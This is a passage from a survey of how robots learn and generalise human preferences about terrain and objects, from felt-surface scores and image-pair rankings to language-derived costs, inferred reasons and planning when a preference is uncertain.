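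In the campus example, grass costs 2 per metre and flower beds cost 5. If the flower bed inherits the cost of grass, its 30 m route costs 60, the same as the pavement route. A tiny error could then send the robot through the flowers, at a true cost of 150 and a regret of 90. PATERN might not detect the new surface, because if the flower bed also looks like grass to the visual network, the two utilities match and the adaptation never starts.

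The same research group (Mao, Warnell and colleagues, 2024) trained a later system, PACER, on a ranking that contains both kinds of preference. They placed grass above loose marble because marble is risky for a wheeled robot, and concrete above grass to protect lawns, even though concrete and grass are both fairly safe to drive on. Body sensors can help explain the low rank of marble, but they don't detect damage to a lawn.

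Like STERLING, PATERN learns from the robot's own driving, so the robot has to travel over a surface before PATERN can learn about it. This doesn't help with surfaces the robot should stay off, such as flower beds or deep mud. Karnan and colleagues also note that PATERN may not be able to infer a preference for a surface that feels unlike any the robot has already walked on.

### Newer ways to learn from feel

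In 2026, researchers used body readings to predict more specific effects of the ground on the robot. Bricarello, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots*, trained a network to predict five results of a footstep from an image taken before the foot lands:

- how far the foot slips
- how much force the ground returns
- how much sideways force the foot sustains relative to the load on it
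- how much energy the robot uses to move
- how quickly the load builds up at touchdown.

The system turns each prediction into a score and combines the scores using weights that the operator can change without retraining. An operator worried about slipping can increase its weight, and the change also applies to surfaces nobody has ranked. This is more flexible than giving a whole surface the rank of its nearest neighbour. However, all five predicted quantities describe what happens to the robot, so the operator cannot use the weights to express a wish to protect flowers. In an indoor demonstration, artificial grass scored only slightly below the laboratory floor, because it was a little more slippery. If real lawns scored similarly, the robot would take almost any shortcut across them.

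*Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) presents COTRATE, a method that needs no ranking from an operator. Someone drives the robot for five minutes on a smooth surface such as asphalt, and the robot then scores other ground by how closely its body readings match those from the smooth surface. A visual network learns to predict these scores while the robot explores. Hindel and colleagues collected about 50,000 images on 11 types of terrain with Spot and the wheeled robot Husky. They judged routes by an effort score based on motor current.

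The robot's routes depend a good deal on which body signals it uses. In one of Hindel and colleagues' test areas, Spot's routes had an average effort of 3.28 with the learned scores, compared with 6.18 with a traction measure and 6.53 with vibration. But minimising effort is different from following an operator's preferences. It keeps Spot off grass because grass takes more effort to walk on. A groundskeeper may want the same thing for an unrelated reason, but Spot might start crossing the lawn if someone mowed it short.

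The scores also depend on the robot. In a forest, Husky drove over low branches without much trouble and took a shortcut, while Spot's legs got stuck and it had to go round on gravel. A robot that uses scores learned for a different type of robot may therefore need to relearn some of them. Hindel and colleagues did this by continuing to train each robot's network on forest data from the other robot.

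Training a network on new terrain, such as mulch, may make it less accurate on terrain it learned earlier, such as grass. PATERN avoids this by retraining on all its data. COTRATE stores 200 image features and reuses them in later training, which raised its accuracy at outlining terrain on the map from 10% to 37% in one test area. Bricarello and colleagues also reuse old data, and they replace the working network only if the new one is better on recent footsteps and not much worse on older ones. In a test with three new surfaces, this check reduced the loss of accuracy on older data by 23.1%, although the test used only one sequence of data.

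### Showing the robot pictures of the ground

PACER instead gets preferences about new ground from the operator, who supplies three pairs of image patches and says which patch in each pair they prefer. The network takes these pairs and an overhead image of the surroundings, and outputs a cost map. To protect a flower bed, the operator can pair a picture of it with a picture of pavement, so the robot never has to step in it. If they change their mind, they can swap the two pictures without retraining the network.

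To make this work, Mao and colleagues had to train the network to follow whatever preferences it receives rather than learn one fixed set. They did this in three phases:

1. Real campus images with a realistic ranking, such as concrete above grass.
2. The same kind of images with the ranking shuffled, so that the network has to use the pairs.
3. Images in which a program replaced some surfaces with artificial textures, so that the network has to match unfamiliar ground to the patches.

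Routes were then planned on aerial maps from around the world, under both realistic and reversed preferences. The figures show how much of each route crossed ground at the lowest and highest of three cost levels.

| Method on unfamiliar maps | Low-cost ground | High-cost ground |
|---|---|---|
| True costs | 91.9% | 2.1% |
| PACER, pairs show ground on the map | 81.9% | 10.2% |
| PACER, pairs show other ground | 53.8% | 44.0% |
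| STERLING | 61.4% | 26.9% |

PACER did much better than STERLING when the operator's pictures showed the terrain the robot was about to cross, but worse when the pictures were irrelevant. The network had learned to use the operator's answers about new terrain, but it still needed those answers.

On unfamiliar maps with reversed preferences, the share of low-cost ground rose from 22.6% after the first training phase to 39.9% after the second and 65.7% after the third. But on familiar maps with realistic preferences, it fell from 96.0% after the first phase to 76.7% after all three. If an operator's preferences never change and the robot stays on one campus, a simpler model may be better.

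Mao and colleagues also tested PACER on Jackal, a wheeled robot, at four campus sites, although the training images came from another robot, Spot. PACER succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 12 for a terrain classifier and 6 for STERLING. STERLING often clipped the edge of unwanted ground because it gives one cost to a whole patch, even when the patch is half pavement and half grass.

### From a strength to a cost difference

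PACER's training maps use evenly spaced costs. With three surfaces, the costs are 0, 0.5 and 1, whether the operator slightly dislikes the middle surface or can barely tolerate it. Its successor, SPACER, accepts any number of pairwise preferences and lets the operator give each one a strength α between 0 and 1.

Mao and colleagues convert the strength into a probability, p = (α + 1)/2, and interpret it as a Bradley–Terry probability of choosing the preferred surface. SPACER's training target uses the formula in reverse:

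cost difference = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln((1 + α) / (1 − α))

For a strength of 0.8, p is 0.9 and the cost difference is ln 9, or about 2.2.

| Strength | Probability | Cost difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 4.6 |

The strength scale is very uneven. Raising the strength from 0.9 to 0.98 adds more to the cost difference than raising it from 0 to 0.5, although an operator using a slider would probably expect the first change to be a small adjustment. At a strength of exactly 1, the formula gives an infinite difference.

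Strengths can also contradict each other. Suppose an operator chooses 0.8 for pavement over grass and 0.8 for grass over flowers. The two cost differences add up to 4.4, so the strength for pavement over flowers should be about 0.98. If the operator chooses 0.9 instead, no set of costs fits all three answers, and the network has to compromise. Mao and colleagues calculated the strengths in their experiments from known costs, so these contradictions never arose. An experiment with ordinary users would show how much they matter.

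### Training SPACER on synthetic terrain

Collecting enough preferences from people to train SPACER would take a lot of work, so Mao and colleagues generated the training data. They started with 12 images of surfaces such as sand, snow, mud and river pebbles. For each example, a program divides a map into irregular regions, fills each with a random surface, and gives each a random cost. It then uses the costs to calculate the preference strengths a consistent operator would give. Because the costs are random, snow may have a low cost in one example and a high cost in the next, so the network can only determine which applies from the preference pairs.

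Twelve images would normally be far too few for a network to learn to recognise terrain in general, so SPACER uses the frozen image encoder and decoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a huge number of images from the internet. The encoder turns the overhead image and the operator's patches into the same kind of representation, which makes them easy to compare. SPACER trains only the part between the encoder and decoder, along with two embeddings that represent a strong preference and no preference. It represents a preference strength of 0.8 as a mixture of 80% of the strong embedding and 20% of the neutral one.

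The loss has two parts:

L = L_preference + λ L_map

L_preference compares the difference between two surfaces' average predicted costs with the difference implied by the strength of the operator's preference. L_map compares the whole predicted map with the correct one, cell by cell. Mao and colleagues set λ so that the preference part was five times as large as the map part. With L_preference alone, training was unstable and the costs grew very large. The average error on three test drives was 0.146 with L_map alone and 0.121 with both parts. Training on real campus images instead of synthetic ones gave an error of 0.116, so using synthetic images reduced accuracy very little.

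L_map keeps costs roughly between 0 and 1, so a difference of 2.2 cannot appear in the output. Mao and colleagues treat the costs as correct only up to scale. In their experiments, they stretched each map so that its lowest and highest costs matched the true ones. This gives the planner information that comparisons between surfaces cannot provide. As the campus example showed, adding the same amount to every surface's cost can change the best route. On a real robot, somebody would have to set the lowest and highest costs, and a bad choice could undo the benefit of choosing preference strengths carefully.

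### How accurate SPACER's costs and routes are

Mao and colleagues first tested SPACER on 860 images from RELLIS-3D, a public collection of off-road scenes with labelled terrain. The table shows the average error in cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three preference orderings. Unlike SPACER and PACER, the segmentation models had the correct cost for every terrain class.

| Method | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Ordering 3 |
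|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation trained on RELLIS-3D | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| SPACER | 0.106 | 0.104 | 0.141 |
| PACER | 0.137 | 0.161 | 0.166 |
| Segmentation trained on synthetic images | 0.300 | 0.291 | 0.295 |

The two segmentation results show how much a method with a fixed list of classes depends on its training data. Segmentation was clearly the best choice when trained on labelled images from the same collection. When trained only on the synthetic images that SPACER had used, its error was two to three times SPACER's. Some of SPACER's apparent errors may come from the dataset, where many labels are coarse or wrong. But averages can hide errors on terrain that covers little of the scene, such as mud, even though an operator might care about it most. Grass covered 68% of the area and mud only 5%, and SPACER's error on mud was about 0.22 in two of the three orderings.

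The planning test used seven aerial maps. On each map, the order of preference stayed the same while the strengths varied. CLIPSeg, which outlines whatever a text prompt names, served as a baseline in two versions. One blended the costs of all likely surfaces, and the other used only the cost of the most likely surface. The table shows average regret.

| Environment | SPACER | PACER | CLIPSeg, blended | CLIPSeg, likeliest |
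|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 33.5 | 40.7 |
| 5 | 25.5 | 6.8 | 13.3 | 71.6 |
| 6 | 16.2 | 7.7 | 302.4 | 241.3 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 71.7 | 60.2 | 63.4 |

SPACER had the lowest regret in five of the seven environments, including all three where the ground looked typical, with green grass and grey concrete. Surfaces looked less typical in the other four, and PACER did better in two of them. Mao and colleagues suggest that these two environments were unusual or that the random starting point of training affected the results, but they did not retrain the model to check. PACER cannot use strengths, so it probably did better there by recognising the surfaces more accurately.

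SPACER's overall lead over PACER depends heavily on the seventh environment. Averaged over the other six, PACER's regret is lower, at 6.2 against SPACER's 8.1. Stating preference strengths is well supported where the network recognises the ground, but SPACER's advantage on odd-looking terrain is much less certain. The planning tests also took place only in simulation.

### Stating preferences in words

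Pairs of patches can show that someone prefers grass to gravel, but not that they prefer grass except beside a building. *OVerSeeC* (Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator write such rules in ordinary language and applies them to a satellite image. A language model first lists the surfaces and objects mentioned in the instruction. CLIPSeg finds them in the image, and a second vision model sharpens their outlines. The language model then writes a short program that turns the outlines into a cost map. Any area left unclassified gets the highest cost, which is a cautious way to treat unknown ground.

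Three people drew routes for each instruction. In one pair of tests, the robot was told to avoid a river in one test and that the river was dry in the other. It could not have learned that the river was dry by walking on familiar ground. The system's routes were on average 15 to 16 m from the routes people drew for the same instruction, and 35 to 89 m from the routes they drew for the other one.

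The language model still has to choose the exact costs, because phrases like "grass should be fine" don't specify them. When the instruction mentioned a baseball field, which the comparison systems had not trained on, Rana and colleagues scored each route by how far down the operator's ranking it went, so lower scores were better. OVerSeeC's score was about 40% lower than the comparison systems' scores, but still four times that of routes planned on a correct map. Shadows and hidden ground also caused errors. The system used a 2024 language model and an older vision model, so newer models would probably improve both steps.

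A robot can also start with preferences derived from text and refine them using images. Schwaiger and colleagues used a language model to generate 307 simple comparisons between types of terrain, from which they set up 16 reference points in a representation shared by text and images. Each point has a score for how easy that kind of ground is to cross, and a new patch gets an average of these scores, weighted towards the points it most resembles. With no images from the target area, the system's results differed from people's judgements in 26.3% of comparisons, using the middle of three tolerances for calling two patches equal. Fine-tuning on 13,248 images reduced this to 12.3%, about the same as for a network trained end to end on those images.

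Starting from language helped most when there were few labelled images, but more language did not help. Disagreement before fine-tuning rose to 29.3% with 27,281 written comparisons instead of 307. One fine-tuned reference point matched the word "ditch" and had a high score, so such a system's scores are worth checking before a robot relies on them.

Some differences between operators have little to do with the type of ground. *PATH* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends routes and speeds to people driving a vehicle remotely. It uses a questionnaire to give each operator a single score on a scale from bold to cautious. Its network predicts several possible cost maps and speed maps, and for a cautious operator the system gives more weight to the highest predicted costs and recommends lower speeds. In tests with 15 operators, its routes were close to those of both bold and cautious drivers,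 and average workload scores fell from 34.7 to 22.2. The method adapts quickly to a new person's attitude to risk, but a single score can't represent preferences about particular terrain, such as keeping off the lawn.

### Choosing how to learn about new ground

When only the lighting has changed, judging the ground by feel is the better choice, because the operator's preferences are the same and the robot can relabel the ground as it walks without interrupting anyone. The same applies to gravel or packed dirt when the operator mainly cares about stability and wear on the robot.

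The operator should state a preference when the reason for it has nothing to do with the robot itself, as with flower beds, private gardens and freshly seeded lawns. The same applies to ground that is dangerous to test, such as deep mud or the edge of a river. If only the order of preference matters, comparing a few pairs of pictures is enough. If the robot will have to decide whether a long detour is worthwhile, the operator should give each preference a numerical strength, then check on some planned routes that the numbers have the intended effect. Words are better for exceptions and for temporary facts that a camera can't show.

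The two approaches could also work together. In *Do You Know the Way?* (Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell, 2025), the system asks a person for quick annotations when it needs them, and a pretrained model lets it learn from only a few. A robot with PATERN's sensors could ask in the same way. If mulch feels unlike any terrain it knows, the robot could send the operator a picture and wait for an answer. If mulch feels like packed dirt, the robot could plan as if it were dirt for the time being and ask later, when the operator is free. The robot should ask about a flower bed before stepping on it, so that request has to be based on the camera image alone.

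## Extending preferences to unfamiliar objects and contexts

A robot watches someone pack a paintbrush for an art class, then must pack for the next class from objects it has never handled. The person will probably want the modelling clay, which looks nothing like a paintbrush, but won't want the toothbrush, which resembles one in shape and name. A robot walking on mulch could fall back on how the ground felt underfoot, but touching a toothbrush won't show whether it belongs in the bag.

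Researchers have tried having the robot infer why a person made a choice and treat two objects as alike if that reason applies to both. For example, if the reason is to pack art supplies, the robot would group clay with a paintbrush. Finding the right reason is difficult because a few demonstrations are usually consistent with several reasons.

### Inferring a reason from a contrast

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, which looks for changes in behaviour that the instruction doesn't explain. In one demonstration, a person steered a Spot robot straight across a shirt on the floor to throw away a can, but in another with the same instruction, they steered it round a drill. The system gives a language model descriptions of both scenes and asks which unstated preferences could explain the difference. One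 answer is that the person avoids electronics. The language model then picks out the objects that matter under that preference, and the robot learns from the demonstrations with everything else masked out of its camera image. Spot later went round a laptop, although no demonstration had included one.

In nine simulated scenarios, this method tended to do better than one that used only the instruction, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four. It trains the robot by imitation, so it doesn't learn a cost function that a planner could reuse.

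Amin and colleagues apply the idea to a learned reward. Their system, GIFT, works in five steps:

1. The language model receives pairs of trajectories through the same scene. One is the person's choice, and the other is an ordinary trajectory such as the shortest path. Each is a series of measurements, such as how close the mug is to the laptop, with a note on what each one means.
2. It returns three possible motivations, with the likeliest first. The prompt tells it to refer to categories of object, such as sharp tools, and not to particular objects.
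3. It turns the motivations into yes-or-no questions that group the training objects, such as whether something is an art supply.
4. For each new object, it names a training object with the same role, or marks the new one as a distractor. The system repeats this ten times and keeps the most common answer.
5. The robot relabels the objects and scores trajectories with the reward it already had.

The score of a new trajectory ξ′ is therefore R(f(ξ′)), where R is the learned reward and f changes the objects' identities but keeps their positions and the robot's movements the same. Suppose R gives a penalty of 4 for carrying coffee over a laptop, and a detour has a penalty of 3. If f maps a phone to a laptop, the robot takes the detour. The robot goes straight over a wooden spoon that f maps to a distractor, because passing over a distractor has no penalty.

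This requires no new demonstrations or retraining, but the robot can only reuse roles that appeared in training. If it was only trained to keep coffee away from electronics, a sleeping cat has no counterpart among the training objects. The language model would probably mark the cat as a distractor, and the robot would carry hot coffee over it.

### Tests on unseen objects

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT with a simulated robot arm on four tasks, using more than 50 objects split between training and testing.

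| Task | Reason behind the person's choices | Gain over the next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a mug | Keep liquids away from things that water damages | about 7% |
| Sweeping up a spill | Move paper items away from the spill | about 7% |
| Packing a backpack | Pack art supplies, or pack reading material | about 20% |
| Filling a drawer | Store valuables, or store electronics | about 20% |

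The gains are in pairwise win rate, averaged over 250 pairs of trajectories per scene. The baselines GIFT was compared with matched objects by image similarity, by description similarity, or by asking the same language model for a match without giving it the inferred reason. The last comparison is the most informative because both methods have the same general knowledge. Without the reason, the language model missed many of the relevant objects.

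The drawer task shows why better measures of similarity wouldn't be enough. In training, the person stored a diamond ring. By both image and name, a paper ring is very close to it, while a MacBook and an iPad are far away, so any similarity threshold loose enough to include the computers also includes the paper ring. Although Amin and colleagues chose the thresholds using the correct answers, the image and text methods still made many errors. The networks behind these methods are old, but a newer one would face the same problem, because a laptop belongs with a diamond ring only if the person is storing valuables.

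For two of the tasks, the researchers also gave demonstrations on a real Franka arm and had the language model infer the reasons behind them. They then scored movements that would each pack or store a different unseen object. GIFT's scores favoured the clay when the aim was to pack art supplies and an iPhone when the aim was to store valuables. This is useful evidence that the inference step can handle real demonstrations, which are less tidy than simulated ones. However, the test covered only which of a handful of objects the reward favours, and the researchers had chosen the reasons themselves.

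### What the error bound covers

Relabelling could distort the reward, so Amin and colleagues derived a limit on the damage:

|R(f(ξ′)) − R(ξ′)| ≤ L Σ (1 − K)

K is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between each moment of the new trajectory and its relabelled version, based on the inferred reason. L is the most that the reward for one moment can differ between two completely dissimilar situations. If a trajectory has 20 moments, each with a similarity of 0.9, and L = 5, relabelling changes the total reward by at most 5 × 20 × (1 − 0.9) = 10.

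The bound is less reassuring than it looks, because it measures the relabelled score against R(ξ′), the learned reward applied directly to the new objects, which GIFT is designed to avoid using. A person would care more about how far the relabelled score is from their true reward. If the true reward also changes smoothly with similarity, the same argument limits that gap to the learned reward's error on the matched training situations plus L Σ (1 − K). But the smoothness assumption holds only if the inferred reason is right. For example, someone setting aside painting supplies wants the brush but not the clay, however similar the two are as art supplies.

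In practice, GIFT uses only the values 0 and 1 for K, so the bound treats a matched object as interchangeable with its counterpart. For example, a phone in a waterproof case gets the same full penalty as a laptop.

GIFT also assumes that every object is labelled correctly. In tests on the Spot robot, Peng and colleagues traced most failures to the vision software, which found the object but described it badly. If the software labels clay as a stone, the language model can't identify it as an art supply.

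### Changing the robot's features with a remark

A spoken or typed remark can indicate the reason for a preference more directly than a demonstration. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system in which a neural network turned each sentence into a cost map, which the planner added to its existing costs. In environments where the planner failed 6.4% of the time, one remark fixed 81% of the failures, and a second raised this to 93%. The planner could get stuck behind an obstacle, so these figures mainly show that people can use words to help a stuck robot reach its goal. The system didn't look for a reason that would apply to objects the person hadn't mentioned.

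*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, presents a system called FLEX that does look for one. It changes the list of features on which the robot's reward depends. Demonstrations still set the weight of each feature. For each remark, a language model makes up to three edits, in this order:

- Add: if no existing feature covers the remark, create one.
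- Generalise: widen a feature that is too specific for the purpose behind the remark.
- Mask: remove features that don't matter.

Given the instruction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add a feature for distance to the laptop, extend it to all electronics, and remove a feature about a wooden bowl. In *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (Chu, 2026), Nathan Dennler, one of the researchers, says language models have learned from many stories of ruined phones and computers that "liquids plus devices leads to things not working".

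The language model writes each feature as a short program that looks up objects by their listed properties. In the coffee task, the properties of both the laptop and the phone include "metal" and "electronic". Using either property would extend the feature from the laptop to the phone, but "metal" would also cover a fork, and a remark about spilling makes "electronic" much more plausible. However, the researchers supply the properties, and they instruct the model in its prompt not to generalise by any others.

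The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in simulated grid worlds with hazards such as stoves and lava. The table shows the reward each method achieved, grouped by which edits the situation required. Rewards range from 0 for the worst route to 1 for the best.

| Method | Add | Generalise | Mask | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Lists everything, then masks | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
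| One open-ended request to the language model | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Generalising was the hardest edit for every method except the open-ended request. It was also the edit on which FLEX most clearly outperformed methods limited to one kind of edit. In separate trials, FLEX made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when masking. If these errors were independent, about one remark in six would lead to at least one wrong edit, so people would still need to watch what the robot did next.

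People may not be able to tell from watching a robot whether it has learned all their preferences. In one simulated sequence, a phone lies so close to a laptop that any path avoiding the laptop also avoids the phone, so the person sees nothing to correct. Once the laptop is gone, a robot that has learned to avoid only laptops carries the coffee over the phone. FLEX usually learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it as the objects changed, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

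Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method on performance, understanding of intent and freedom from unwanted side effects. They rated it significantly higher than the masking method only on understanding of intent, and did not rate it significantly easier to use than either method. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward. No one has yet used FLEX to correct a physical robot live.

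FLEX uses remarks only to decide which features matter. If someone asks the robot to stay even further from the laptop, FLEX doesn't use the request to increase the weight on that distance. *Masked IRL* (2025) builds language into reward learning itself. A language model marks the parts of the scene that matter for an instruction, and training penalises a reward that changes when the other parts do. Masked IRL also uses the demonstration to interpret vague instructions.

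### When context changes how much a feature counts

Both GIFT and FLEX make a yes-or-no decision about whether an object matters, but how much the same object matters often changes. A robot can pass over a cold stove, but should keep its distance as the stove heats up. A reward that depends only on distance to the stove can't represent this, and learning a separate reward for every temperature would take a great many questions.

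*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), later retitled *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*, separates the effect of context from the person's priorities. A small network takes each feature along with the state of the scene and outputs an adjusted value, called a calibrated feature. The reward is a weighted sum of these values.

Suppose closeness to the stove and heat both range from 0 to 1, and the adjusted value is closeness multiplied by heat. The robot's direct path has a closeness of 0.8, and a detour has a penalty of 2.

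| Stove | Adjusted closeness | Cost at a weight of 4 | Cost at a weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half heat | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Full heat | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

With a weight of 4, the robot makes the detour only at full heat. If the person is in a hurry and the weight falls to 2, the robot always goes straight. It has to learn the new weight, but it can keep what it has learned about heat.

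The robot learns the adjustment by showing a person two situations and asking in which one it better respects a single feature, such as distance from the laptop. Holding an empty cup near the laptop respects that feature better than holding a full one. People can also answer that the two are equal, which is how the robot learns that distance from a cold stove doesn't matter. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the answers into a training target, using the adjusted feature in place of the total reward.

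In simulated tasks with a block, a cup and a utensil, this approach needed a tenth as many preference questions as a method that learned from many tasks together. With only five to ten questions, its rewards were up to 15% more accurate. But these counts cover only the last stage of learning. Before that, each method had used 100 questions when one feature depended on context, or 300 when three did. A person who wants help with a single task would still have to answer those first. The approach's advantage also shrank when all three features depended on context.

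In simulation, the networks didn't fully learn that a feature stops mattering when the stove is off or the cup is empty, even though such cases motivated the work. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to choosing questions at random, which can miss important situations. When 12 people taught the robot how far to keep from a person and from a stove, their ratings of the result improved with more questions but levelled off between 50 and 100 per feature. This suggests better-chosen questions would help more than longer sessions.

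### Turning stored rules into weights for indoor navigation

People can also describe in words how context matters. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, built an indoor navigation system that stores such statements as readable rules. A vision-language model describes the camera image, including the room, the lighting, the objects and whether anyone is present. A language model then uses the person's comment to add, change or delete a rule tied to a context. In later scenes, another language model selects the rules that apply and turns them into four weights between 0 and 1, for short routes, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed. A navigation policy trained by trial and error takes these weights as input, so the robot's behaviour can change without retraining.

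The system still has to decide how widely to apply a comment. If someone in a dim kitchen asks the robot to slow down, the reason could be the light, the kitchen or the people in it. When the comment doesn't specify the context, the system fills it in from the current scene. This could tie the rule to a spurious cue, such as the kitchen when the person was worried about the dark. Because the rule is written down, the person can find the mistake and fix it.

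Sethuraman and colleagues tested the parts separately. On 70 indoor photographs, most of the vision-language models identified the room 98.6% of the time, but even the best found only 54.2% of the objects. These models are now old, and the researchers expected newer ones to change these results. Still, the result shows how much GIFT and FLEX gain from receiving a complete list of objects. Across 27 scenes, the average error in the weights ranged from 0.10 with the best language model to 0.44 with the worst.

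When asked to keep more distance from people, a Toyota robot did so on average in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket. Over five runs per condition, the average distance rose from 1.01 to 1.25 m in the office, from 1.42 to 2.01 m in the kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 m in the supermarket. When asked to take an efficient route through the kitchen, the robot shortened its path from 3.26 to 2.96 m but slowed from 0.24 to 0.09 m/s. At those speeds, the trip would take about 33 seconds instead of 14. The researchers had defined efficiency as a short path, but someone in a hurry would probably mean a short travel time.

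The system also responds slowly to a new context. Describing the scene took 9.6 seconds on average, and updating the weights took another 3.3. The robot keeps moving in the meantime, and at 0.2 m/s it covers about 2.6 m, more than the length of its usual route in the supermarket. A rule about people is therefore little help when somebody steps out from behind a shelf, and the navigation policy has to handle that by itself. The researchers also warn that the robot's behaviour could change suddenly if the vision model falsely detects or misses a person.

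### When the plausible reason is not this person's reason

A language model guesses why someone packed a paintbrush based on what people usually do with paintbrushes. If the person packed it to clean a keyboard, the model would wrongly infer that they wanted art supplies, and the robot would fill the bag with clay. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that its method handles widely held preferences easily but "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones".

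Such differences may be common. When Forsey-Smerek and colleagues let people teach their own preferences about sharp utensils, six of the 12 participants wanted roughly the same thing when the robot was near a person, and the other six described five different variations. For the stove, seven agreed and five each had their own version. The group is small, and a variation on a common preference is much less serious than a completely different reason. But the variation weakens the case for relying on typical preferences, and the best results for inferred reasons don't address it, because Amin and colleagues chose the reasons in their tests and the participants who corrected FLEX were told which preference to teach.

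A robot can ask the person when it is unsure. In Peng and colleagues' system, the language model assigns a probability to each possible preference, and the system uses entropy to measure how spread out the probabilities are. If the entropy is above 1.0, the robot asks the person to describe the preference in their own words. For example, it would ask if there were three equally likely preferences, which have an entropy of 1.1 using natural logarithms. Entropy was higher for personal matters such as a favourite food, and in a study with 12 people, asking led to better results than guessing.

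This catches cases where the language model is uncertain, but not those where it is confident and wrong. If it wrongly gives a probability of 0.9 to art supplies and 0.05 to each of two other explanations, the entropy is only about 0.4, so the robot won't ask and the keyboard cleaner gets the clay.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for doubt in the person's behaviour instead. As in their method for choosing comparisons, the robot picks out features that the demonstrations handled inconsistently, such as distance to a laptop. The person could be indifferent to the feature or could have overlooked it, so the robot names it and requests more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, the learned reward improved slightly when the robot explained its request in this way and also gave the named feature more weight in the new demonstrations.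 The reward got slightly worse after unexplained requests, or when people first watched the robot's current behaviour. Participants had been told to care about the laptop, so the study shows that naming a feature directs attention to it, but not whether the robot can recognise real indifference.

To avoid asking people about every fork and apple on the table, the system uses a language model to discard features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary. This is sensible for most users, but it means the robot will never ask about an unusual preference.

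Another approach is to keep the reason for each preference visible to people. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis, stores each preference as a default with exceptions and a reason. In one example, the robot keeps a medium distance, but stays further away when it approaches from the user's side, because the user was uncomfortable with it entering their personal space. If the reason is wrong, a user or carer can correct it before it affects anything else. In Sethuraman and colleagues' study, 24 people rated the rules written from their comments above 6 out of 7 on average for being easy to interpret. They judged only the text and didn't see the robot act on the rules, so the ratings don't show whether the rules apply in the right situations.

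A concrete question may be easier to answer than one about motives. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot helping with a salad couldn't tell which recipe the person had in mind, so it asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl. A packing robot could similarly hold up the clay and ask whether to pack it, since clay belongs with art supplies but not with painting supplies. Suppose the language model assigns a probability of 0.9 to art supplies and 0.1 to painting supplies, and the person's answer fits their true reason nine times out of ten. If they turn the clay down, the two reasons become equally likely, so a single answer cancels out a strong initial guess. For a cup of coffee, a paperback would be a good test, because water ruins it but it isn't electronic.

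Such questions can only distinguish between reasons the language model has generated. If cleaning a keyboard isn't on its list, a person who turns down the clay will make the robot more likely to pack watercolours. People therefore also need a way to tell the robot that none of the listed reasons is right.

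## Planning when the learned preference may be wrong

A delivery robot can avoid a 60 m pavement detour by crossing 20 m of mulch, but it has no evidence of what its operator thinks of mulch. A planner that stores only one penalty per map cell must assign one to mulch, and it then searches as if that number were as well supported as the penalty for pavement. If the planner also records how uncertain each penalty is, the robot can respond to that uncertainty by taking the detour, asking the operator or stopping.

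A run-time procedure that combines the methods in this section has five steps:

1. Remove every route that breaks a fixed limit, such as one that hits something or enters a no-go area.
2. Check the remaining routes for ground, objects or circumstances unlike those in the training data.
3. Give anything unfamiliar several possible costs, each with a probability.
4. Find the best route under each possible cost. If it is the same route every time, take it.
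5. If it isn't, compare the best route available now with the cost of asking first. Stop if no route is acceptable and nobody can answer.

### What an answer about the mulch is worth

Suppose mulch costs 1 per metre with probability 0.8 and 10 per metre with probability 0.2.

| | Operator accepts mulch (0.8) | Operator dislikes mulch (0.2) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the mulch | 20 | 200 | 56 |
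| Take the pavement | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ask, then choose | 20 | 60 | 28, plus the cost of asking |

The mulch has a slightly lower expected cost than the pavement but a much higher worst-case cost. A reliable answer from the operator lowers the expected cost from 56 to 28, so asking is worthwhile if the operator's time and the delay together add less than 28. If the operator's answers are right only nine times in ten, asking lowers the expected cost by 22.

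An answer is worth most when the decision is close. If the chance of dislike were 1%, it would be worth only 1.4, because the robot would almost always be right to cross. At 90% it would be worth 4. One answer can also serve many trips, so a question not worth asking for one parcel may be worth asking for a month of deliveries.

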